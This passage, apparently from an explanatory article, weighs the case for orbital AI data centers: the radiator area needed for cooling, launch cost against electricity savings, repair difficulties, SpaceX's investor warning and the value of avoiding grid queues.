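Cooling is harder because there is no air or water to carry heat away. A satellite has to radiate it into space. For a flat radiator that gives off heat from both sides, the area needed is approximately

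$$A = \frac{P}{2\sigma T^4}$$

where $P$ is the heat in watts, $T$ is the radiator's temperature in kelvins and $\sigma$ is a physical constant, $5.67 \times 10^{-8}$. At 20°C, each megawatt needs about 1,200 square meters, the figure The Next Web gives. The example cluster would need 120,000 square meters, or about 17 soccer fields. At 60°C it would need 40% less, but the chips would have to run hotter. Heat from the sun and the Earth would increase the area.

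Free power in orbit would save the example cluster only $44 million a year compared with grid power at $50/MWh. An eight-GPU H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, so the servers for 100,000 chips would weigh roughly 1,600 tonnes. Launching them at $200 per kilogram, far below current prices, would cost about $325 million, or more than seven years of the savings on electricity. Engineers could remove some of that weight, but they would have to add solar panels, radiators and radiation protection.

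An orbital cluster would also be harder to repair. Hardware faults interrupted Llama 3's training several times a day, and technicians on the ground can replace a broken part. If 2% of an orbital cluster's chips were not working, the lost computing would cost about as much as free electricity would save.

SpaceX has told investors that orbital data centers depend on unproven technology and may not be commercially viable (Wang, 2026, *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable*). Companies list even remote risks in filings to investors, so the warning alone is weak evidence of the odds. Tom's Hardware quotes a more specific warning that orbital AI at scale would need "significantly more" chips than SpaceX can currently get.

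The better argument for orbit is that it avoids grid queues and local opposition. A year's head start would be worth $2.1 billion to the example cluster, enough to pay for a very expensive launch. But an orbital cluster would have to start sooner than the fastest sites on the ground, such as Colossus 2, which took only eight months.
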